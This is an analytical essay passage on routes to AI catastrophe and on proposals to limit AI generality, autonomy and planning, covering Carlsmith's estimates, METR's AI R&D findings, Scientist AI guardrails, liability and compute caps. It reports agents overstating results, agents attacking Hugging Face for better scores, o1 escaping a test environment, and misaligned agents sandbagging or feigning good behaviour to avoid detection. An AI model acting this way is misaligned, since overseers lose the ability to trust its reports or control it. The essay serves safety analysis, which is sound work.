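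A trillion dollars of damage is more than the figures Carlsmith gives for Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) and the Chernobyl disaster (about $770 billion). He expects smaller failures to come first as warnings, so this premise requires people to respond to them badly. He thinks they might, and cites climate change, which decades of scientific agreement have not solved.

Carlsmith also does not assume that power-seeking systems would succeed. They would need things like money, computing power, secrecy and human help, which are all hard to get on a large scale. A system that outperforms the best individual people may still lose to a large organisation with AI of its own. Serious failures could also lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These corrections might fail if AI improved too quickly for people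 to learn from one failure before the next, or if caution put developers at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Much of an increase that size could come from AI progress alone. If the first two premises in the table were certain, the other four figures would give 9.9 per cent, even with no change of view about alignment. The agents of 2026 have made those two premises more likely, though METR's finding that agents were poor strategists in the spring is a reason not to treat them as certain. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about this kind of risk than he took the median view at Anthropic to be.

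### How far to trust the multiplication

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make an estimate too low. Six premises at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent, while three give 51 per cent. If people are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, an author can lower the estimate just by splitting the argument into more premises.

It is also hard to reason as if the earlier premises were true. Judging whether power-seeking would grow into the disempowerment of humanity requires picturing a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite the warnings. Institutions in that world have failed badly at least once, so they are more likely to fail again than we would guess from today's institutions. An estimate that ignores this will be too low. Carlsmith was aware of both problems and added a version of the argument with fewer premises, though he points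 out that this can hide how many things have to go wrong.

The premises also describe only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The total understates the risk further if other routes count. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* models a range of scenarios on the assumption that people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070. It estimates the chance of existential catastrophe at about 6 per cent through loss of control and about 12 per cent through any AI-related route, so about half the estimated risk does not depend on losing control of an AI system.

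Critics such as Thorstad think the estimate is far too high because some of its premises are weak. Thorstad thinks training rarely produces dangerous goals, which counts against the premise about alignment. He also argues that an agent can have a use for power without taking it at everyone else's expense, which counts against the two premises about damage and disempowerment. The power-seeking theorem doesn't settle this, because it concerns optimal agents rather than the trained agents the premises describe.

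Because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together, disagreements about individual premises can change the total greatly. The total is 0.05 per cent if the three premises that Thorstad's objections affect are each given 10 per cent, and 25 per cent if they are each given 80 per cent. Estimates differed even more when Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own in 2021. Thorstad's was 0.00002 per cent, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77 per cent. The premises are useful for finding where two people disagree, but a method that allows answers this far apart can't show which of them is right.

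### Agents that build their successors

AI agents can also speed up the work of making better AI agents, even if none of them are misaligned. This would not be a catastrophe in itself, but it could leave people less time to deal with every other problem.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the most detailed outside view so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research and development. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, along with staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain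 the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one.) The unreleased models make this argument hard to maintain.

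Outsiders can't check much of the case. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR does have a record of disagreeing with the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

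A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, though she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI models improve through more computing power and through better methods, and research assistance speeds up only the methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double:

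0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally. In her simple economic model, output then rises with the square root of the work done if computing power stays fixed, so tripling output would take nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she thinks the current figure may be about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

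Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit but is weak confirmation, because METR's May review criticised the company's earlier staff survey and warned that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Output figures can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

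A test by Epoch AI found more limited abilities in agents working alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method.

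These findings are compatible, because researchers can work much faster if agents write the code and run the experiments, even if people still supply most of the new ideas. The need for human ideas would then limit how far the process could go. But this limit applies to two particular models, and Epoch's test provides little evidence of how long it will last. The overstated write-ups are a problem either way, because a team that works faster from inaccurate reports will build on more mistakes.

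How quickly the effect compounds depends on whether agents improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the latest generation of models took 12 months to develop. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into the following year. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the next five will take nearly four years. If discoveries get harder exactly as fast as agents speed up the search, each generation will still take 12 months. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The same findings are also consistent with the slower cases.

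Sienicki and Sienicki describe this feedback as a risk amplifier that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. If significant new abilities arrive every three months and safeguards take six months to adapt, the safeguards are always designed for an older system. But existing safeguards may already cover the new abilities, developers can delay a release until new safeguards are ready, and the same agents can work on safety. This route needs a lot of autonomy but not much breadth, since skill in AI research alone would be enough. The agents must also be able to plan long projects, though they don't need to outwit anyone to carry them out.

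### People who supply the harmful goal

Misuse can happen even when a system is aligned with its user, because the user wants to do harm and the system helps. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is more dangerous when used this way, so making models more obedient doesn't help unless they also refuse harmful requests or someone restricts who can use them.

Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 show what agents add. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such hacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, December 2026) reports that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting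 critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose about eightfold. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest.

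The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Persistence can matter more than skill. Suppose a criminal working by hand attacks ten companies a week and gets into 2 per cent of them, or about one every five weeks. If the same criminal uses agents to attack 1,000 companies a week and gets into only 1 per cent, that is ten companies every week, or 50 times as many as before.

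The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Societies can recover from these crimes, which are far less severe than a catastrophe. The worse outcomes people usually propose involve biological weapons or the seizure of political power.

For biological weapons, the important quantity is uplift, or how much more a person can do with AI than with ordinary sources of information. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that good answers to biology questions don't show that someone could do the laboratory work. High scores on knowledge tests, such as those SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, are therefore only part of the evidence.

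A seizure of power could involve AI that works exactly as its operators intend. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. AI agents that did enough of these people's work would remove that check. They would need to be competent in many fields and able to act with little supervision, but the strategy could come from the people giving the orders.

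### Many agents and a gradual handover

A disaster could also come from many systems that each do roughly what their owners want. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use agents built on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. A failure could spread from one to another, as when a power cut stops a bank's computers. In a military crisis, automated systems on both sides could leave commanders too little time to check whether a warning is real.

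Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected losses in different sectors always sum to the expected total, however closely the sectors are connected. But someone who estimates each loss in isolation will often get it wrong, because a power cut does more harm in a hospital when the telephones have failed too. Each sector's true expected loss includes this compounding, so an assessor has to study the sectors together to estimate it.

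People can also lose control without an accident. Suppose a city lets an AI agent draft its decisions on housing benefit. The agent is quick and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, so officials approve nearly everything and the city stops replacing staff who retire. Ten years later, officials still sign each decision, but none of them could work out a claim by hand or explain how the rules ought to change. If the same thing happened in companies, courts and ministries, people could keep their formal authority after losing most of their influence. Competition would make it harder to go back, since a company that returned to human decisions might lose business to rivals that didn't.

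Humans could lose control of their future to AI systems even if no single system became dominant. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, although no one person or institution rules the world. He was writing about misaligned systems that seek power, but the comparison also applies to a slow handover to systems that do not seek power.

The weak point of this story is its assumption that the handover would be permanent. People can usually take back a task they have delegated, at some cost. The city in the example could hire and train new staff within a few years. For the handover to count as an existential catastrophe, every realistic way of reversing it would have to disappear, and nobody has shown why that would happen.

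Sienicki and Sienicki list the factors that matter on different routes. For autonomous misalignment, they include capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment and weak safeguards. They drop autonomy, persistence and strategic competence for misuse, organisational failure and reckless competition between developers. For misuse, they also add the severity of the user's purpose. They haven't measured any of these factors, and they say that leaving one out doesn't prove it irrelevant. The autumn cyberattacks suggest that persistence, at least, belongs in the list for misuse. The table applies their approach to the four routes and adds generality, which they don't list separately.

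| Route | Generality | Autonomy | Strategic planning | Misaligned system needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Helpful, though great skill in a few powerful fields might do | Usually high | Essential | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Low: one field is enough | High | Needed for long projects, not against opponents | No |
| Misuse | Depends on the harm | Increases the scale | The user can supply it | No |
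| Interacting agents or gradual handover | High across the economy, though each system can be narrow | Moderate: people may still sign off decisions | Little | No |

Only power-seeking clearly depends on all three properties, so the claim that they compound risk applies mainly to that route. Removing one of them would do much less to prevent misuse or a gradual handover than to prevent power-seeking.

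### Expert estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, before agents were in wide use. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for extinction within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk.

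These numbers are estimates of different things, though they look similar. Carlsmith's covers one route up to 2070, Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, and the scenario model's 12 per cent assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives. The people who give such estimates are also an unrepresentative sample. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being worried about them, and that he is too.

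The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probability estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they have a tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of past cases or tested theory. That is a good reason not to use figures such as 5 or 10 per cent in a cost-benefit calculation, but it does not suggest that the true risk is small, since a confident estimate of zero would lack the same evidence.

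### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because failures make institutions cautious. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

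Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. People decide what a system can access, however capable it is, and they rarely give important work to a system that hasn't proved itself on lesser tasks. Engineers already know many ways to limit the damage from unreliable components, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and minimal permissions. If this argument is right, several of Carlsmith's figures are too high, because dangerous systems would seldom get into positions where they could do a trillion dollars of damage, and people would have time to correct those that did.

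The events of 2026 give this view considerable support. Familiar precautions could have prevented most of the harm at Hugging Face and nearly all the autumn cyberattacks that the British agency saw. METR judged that a determined company could still have shut down a rogue deployment.

But slow adoption offers little protection inside the companies that build AI. They adopt their own agents faster than anyone else, and automated research happens inside them too. The Hugging Face attack happened before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust the research model behind most of it. OpenAI's choice to switch off some of its safeguards was a normal human failure, but it shows that ordinary safeguards depend on people continuing to want them.

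Trials on minor tasks are also less reassuring for a system that plans. A faulty sepsis tool fails in front of the doctors testing it, but Carlsmith points out that a misaligned agent with long-term goals might behave well long after people start using it, because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. The agents of 2026 seem too short-sighted and careless to keep this up for long. If later agents could, a good record on small tasks would no longer show that they were safe with large ones.

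If AI is a normal technology, we should expect investigators of future incidents to keep finding that someone had left out a known precaution, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. If Carlsmith's premises are closer to the truth, we should expect serious incidents to begin happening at well-run organisations with their safeguards switched on.

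## Whether useful systems can do without one of the properties

If power-seeking depends on generality, autonomy and planning together, developers could reduce the danger by leaving one of them out. Researchers have proposed ways to do this for each property, but every proposal would mean losing something users or companies want.

### Narrow systems and networks of services

The simplest way to remove generality is to build a system for one job. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can train a model only on data for the task, or distil it from a general model, which means training a smaller model to copy the larger one's answers in a single field. Developers can also restrict what the system does, so that a driving system can only drive. Such a system would lack most of the skills it needs to escape human control,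 though Bengio's team warns that several narrow systems might still collude. Developers would also have to build and test a separate system for every job.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a network of specialised systems, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", could do everything a general agent could. In one of his examples, a single powerful agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In Drexler's network, separate systems would model cells, propose experiments and criticise one another's plans, while people decided what to fund and how to treat patients. No system would have the overall goal of curing cancer.

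The services can still know a lot about the world. A translation system works better if it understands the subject of the text. Drexler limits their tasks rather than their knowledge, and suggests controlling what information each system receives, restarting it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing, and having independent systems check its work. These checks are much weaker if the checkers share a fault. Three independent reviewers that each miss a dangerous plan 10 per cent of the time would all miss it once in 1,000 cases, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot could all miss it once in ten.

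Drexler thinks this approach sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality, though he acknowledges critics who expect high development costs. Later developments partly support the critics, since companies now usually train one general model and adapt it to many jobs. Claude's protein work looks more like Drexler's network because Claude ran specialised design programs, but Claude is itself a general model.

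Drexler also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. Connected services might behave like an agent that nobody designed, and a comprehensive set of services would include one that builds dangerous agents for anyone who asks.

### Human decisions and stated failure rates

Another option is to keep a powerful general system but leave the decisions to people. According to the writer Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "tool AI" for this in 2011. Karnofsky describes an agent as calculating which action would score best on some measure and then taking it, whereas a tool does the same calculation and displays the result. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it compares routes and leaves the driver to choose.

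Aguirre uses the term more broadly, for any AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he says human control requires people to make the key decisions and developers to guarantee limits on what the system can do wherever it acts alone. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

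Testing alone can rarely establish the probability of a rare failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million tasks without a failure. Even that would prove little if the system could recognise tests. Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has some property, such as always allowing a person to shut it down, though people would still have to decide when to do so. When he wrote, engineers could prove only simple properties of fairly short programs, but he expected AI proof software to make such proofs possible for the programs around a model and perhaps for the model itself.

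Aguirre believes people would lose surprisingly little by using tools, though he admits that cures for diseases would take longer. He argues that humanity can build more powerful systems later, once it knows how to make them safe, but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for humanity as a whole, but a weak one for people who are ill now and need those cures sooner.

Tool AI fails if the people in charge approve things they don't understand. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of a plan may omit a serious downside or make the plan look as attractive as possible. People also check less as they come to trust a tool. Even a tool that works perfectly can help someone run scams or make a weapon. Aguirre says only that society may be able to manage such tools.

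### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio's team, argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The team proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would understand the world but have no goals of its own, and could only answer questions with probabilities.

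It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. In simplified form, given data *D*,

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

The sum runs over all theories *T*. A theory's weight, P(*T* | *D*), depends on how well it explains the data and how briefly it can be stated. Each extra bit of length halves its starting weight.

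For example, an agent running a waterworks might want to switch off a pump for maintenance. Two theories explain the plant's records equally well. Under the simpler theory, the other pump will cope, and the chance of losing the water supply is only 1 per cent. Under the second, both pumps share a worn part, and the chance is 50 per cent. The second theory takes two more bits to state, so it has a quarter of the first one's weight, giving weights of 80 and 20 per cent. The estimated risk is (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.5), or about 11 per cent. A system that relied only on the best theory would estimate 1 per cent. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up like this, so a neural network would approximate the result.

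Scientist AI could also check agents in the same way, a role its designers call a guardrail. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the chance is above a set limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, the pump would stay on. The designers say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, since a more capable agent might find ways around it.

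It is harder to keep the predictor from acquiring goals in training. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as they do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labeling most training text as somebody's claim. If a website states that a chemical is harmless, the system learns only that the website said so. It then has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, with its truth being one possible explanation for why the website made it. If this works, the system should answer a question about the chemical with an honest estimate instead of the answer a person would typically give.

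The Scientist AI proposal also rules out any training signal that depends on what the system's answers cause. Suppose a system forecasts bank failures. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Rewarding forecasts for coming true could therefore teach the system to cause bank failures. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, and its developers couldn't choose between saved versions of the model based on how their predictions turned out in use. It could still predict the effects of its own answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.

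### What the safety proof covers

Bengio and colleagues give a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. They group all the predictors that training could produce by how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share. Then

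P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion in each group is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the difficult part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, and that *R* should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They illustrate the argument about *R* with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

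They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is doubtful. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on one kind of bad behaviour produced many others, which suggests that a single internal change can cause many related errors. If even one predictor in a million had a quirk that made it underestimate every harm to users, *R* would be at least one in a million. Those experiments used ordinary language models, so they don't show that Scientist AI would have such a quirk, but they are a reason to measure *R* directly.

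Nobody can yet compute *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could show that an estimate of *R* is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove the estimate right. The proof also measures safety against the best probabilities the data support, so it doesn't cover hazards missing from the data. And a limit on each action does not limit the total risk. If a guardrail approves 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for a whole period of use, but leave the details to future work.

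### What LawZero has built

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work.

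Funding for Scientist AI has come well ahead of the evidence that it would work. The research listed on LawZero's website includes theory and experiments on existing language models, such as whether they can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no test of a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's November article describes the system as still under construction. The most important assumptions therefore remain untested, including that the system would separate what is true from what people claim.

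A simpler version of the guardrail could be ready sooner. The 2025 plan was to start by fine-tuning an existing language model to explain how an action might cause harm and estimate the risk. This would be much easier than training a new kind of model from scratch, but the guardrail would inherit any human-like drives the language model had acquired.

### Shorter planning horizons

A less drastic option is to let an agent plan only over a short period. Drexler argues that tasks with limits on time and resources don't naturally give a system instrumental goals such as self-preservation. If an agent's only goal is to finish a report by noon, it has no reason to prevent anyone from turning it off at one o'clock.

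One way to limit long-term planning is to lower the discount factor, so that distant rewards hardly count. The agent then has little reason to pursue a long scheme to gain power, but also little reason to finish a long project properly. A firm cut-off at the end of each task avoids this problem, because rewards before the cut-off can count in full. But the agent may still seek power that would help it before then. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so over a few days to get a better score on their current tests.

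Developers can also divide a long project into short tasks. For example, they could split a month of a skilled person's work, or 167 hours, into about 21 tasks of eight hours each. But somebody has to choose those tasks and make sure the results fit together. The agents save less labour if a person does this, and if another agent does it, that agent needs the long planning horizon the developers were trying to avoid.

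Separate runs can also combine into a longer effort, as they did when OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a shared server. A limit on each run is therefore much less useful unless developers also control what passes between runs. Even then, the limit may not work, because developers can set the length of a training task but can't directly choose how far into the future the resulting model's goals extend.

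### How a tool becomes an agent

A short program can turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop like the one in Codex. The program repeatedly prompts the tool for the next action an agent would take toward some goal, then carries out that action. The tool doesn't need memory or goals of its own, because the program supplies both. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a system called Scientist AI, acknowledges that users could do this to the system, on purpose or by accident.

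They reply that the goal would at least be written in ordinary software, where people can inspect it, and that another copy of Scientist AI could check each action. This is an advantage over a goal that emerges unseen in training, but it does little against a user who wants to cause harm and can remove the check. Aguirre would strictly limit the public release of powerful systems because users can usually strip the safeguards from a model once they have their own copy.

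Even an honest request for a plan can lead to the AI acting as an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, points out that the AI is one of the resources available to its user, so the best plan for reaching a goal may be to let the AI pursue it. Bengio's team suggests asking questions about an imaginary world in which the AI's answers have no effect. But if that world contradicts the data, its probability is zero, and the formula for a conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the formula, so a hidden goal could influence the result. The team therefore proposes that the guardrail reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

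*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't keep an AI a mere tool just by wanting to, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio's team largely agrees with this view of current methods, which is why they want to train Scientist AI differently.

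Another essay, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, argues that good planning tools could make later agents more dangerous, because those agents could use the tools immediately. It considers speeding up work on agents and slowing work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while the tools are still weak. This makes sense only if people are certain to build dangerous agents anyway. If they can still wait or choose not to build them, it would bring the danger forward for no benefit.

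### Why companies want agents

Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents in the market, partly because people slow tools down. A company gains more by removing the person as the AI gets better. If an AI does five minutes of work and a person takes five minutes to check it, dropping the check doubles the speed. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes five and a half minutes with the check and half a minute without it, so dropping the check makes it 11 times as fast.

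Human involvement may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. The humans' main job now is to prepare opening moves.

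Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can run the most informative experiment or spend longer on a difficult question. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by taking no action except to answer. So the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

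The Scientist AI proposal offers a partial answer. The system could suggest the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could carry them out. If two equally likely theories predict opposite results, one reliable experiment is enough to decide between them, while an experiment for which both predict the same result doesn't help. A predictor can work this out without preferring either result. This keeps much of the benefit of choosing what to learn, but people still have to run the experiments, so it doesn't answer the argument about speed.

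Drexler replies that he expects senior people to keep their authority over strategic decisions. An executive can quickly choose from a list of excellent options, so handing the final choice to an AI system would save little time and add risk. The argument is more convincing for a company's annual budget than for trading or cyberdefence, where a few seconds can matter. Drexler accepts that some tactical decisions may have to be made faster than a human could make them.

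Agent use in 2026 supports Gwern's prediction about the direction of the market. AI companies rely on agents for significant engineering work, criminals also use them, and Claude Code users tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience.

In Anthropic's usage data, most agent actions still had some human involvement. Many companies are buying something between a tool and an agent. This may be because they value human control, or only because agents still make too many mistakes. If mistakes are the main reason, companies will remove more of the human checks as agents improve. The 2026 data fit both explanations, so they don't show that companies would keep human control once agents became reliable.

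### People who supply the strategy

People can supply the planning that an AI system lacks. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals and made no long-term plans. The people behind it chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation. With much more capable tools, a government agency could break into foreign networks, influence public opinion and make other institutions depend on it, while its staff decided when to act and when to hide. The agency and its tools together would have all three properties, even if no single tool did.

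This is arguably an old problem, since people have always used powerful technology to gain power. Societies have more experience stopping people than stopping misaligned AI. Conspirators have to communicate, which can expose them, but this protection weakens as AI tools replace people who might have refused to help or informed the police.

Human attention also limits what such a group can do. Someone who makes one decision a minute for eight hours can direct only 480 actions a day. To direct many more, that person would have to let the system make some of the decisions, so it would no longer be just a tool.

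## Laws, company rules and proposals aimed at the combination

Companies have commercial reasons to combine generality, autonomy and planning, so few are likely to leave one out unless a rule binds their competitors too. Most existing rules don't mention the combination. They apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or to one danger such as cyberattacks, so they deal with the three properties only indirectly.

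### Liability for systems with all three properties

Aguirre's proposal follows the combination most closely. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from any advanced system that is highly general, capable and autonomous. His third property is intelligence rather than planning. Under ordinary fault-based liability, a victim generally has to show that the company did something wrong. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, as the owner of a wild animal does when it hurts someone. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies behind a system would be responsible and would have to divide the bill among themselves. The rule would cover those who create or host the system, but not its end users. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges.

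A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the properties or that the risk is manageable. Aguirre's examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a powerful general system that largely can't act on its own. Suppose a company's coding agent qualifies for the exemption because it needs approval for every command. If an update lets it run commands without approval, the company could lose the exemption, even though the model hasn't changed. Few other proposals deal so directly with autonomy that a developer adds after training.

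Courts would mostly apply the rule after someone had been hurt, though Aguirre would also let judges halt clearly dangerous activities. Liability after the fact suits moderate harms better than catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, but the expected liability of a developer worth $1 trillion is at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful.

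Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks. He still supports it because legislators could introduce it quickly, while a regulator is setting up a licensing system. Developers of weaker systems might only have to notify the regulator. Developers of the most capable ones would need numerical guarantees of safety and control before they began. Independent auditors and government agencies would check the evidence.

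### Caps on computing power

Aguirre would also cap the computation an AI system can use, whatever its properties. Developers would report all models that use more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in total or run faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. Governments would forbid anything above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 per second. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the limit on the total in about 116 days. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.

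He thinks governments could enforce the caps because so few companies make the necessary chips. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Chipmakers could build in controls, such as a licence that an authority must keep renewing or a list of the other chips each chip may connect to. An authority could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.

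A fixed cap on computation gets weaker as AI systems need less computation to reach the same performance. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect smaller companies and cheaper hardware. Aguirre concedes that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, and that regulators would then have to judge risk or capability directly.

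### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter rule that targets planning. They would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting, so that a regulator could discover a forbidden project before developers finished it.

The proposed ban rests on the argument that tests can't show whether such an agent is safe, so the decision whether to allow it has to be made before it exists. Requiring human approval for each action might not exempt an agent, because the ban depends on how well the agent plans, not on how closely people supervise it.

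It is hard to say where "sufficiently capable" begins. Coding agents already plan work that would take a person hours, and few people want to ban them. Estimates of METR's time horizon are too uncertain to serve as a legal limit. If the limit were 24 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.6 was above or below it. Measuring a time horizon also requires a finished agent that tries its best, and a misaligned agent might deliberately do badly. A regulator who wants to act before training would have to base the limit on the resources that go into it, chiefly computing power.

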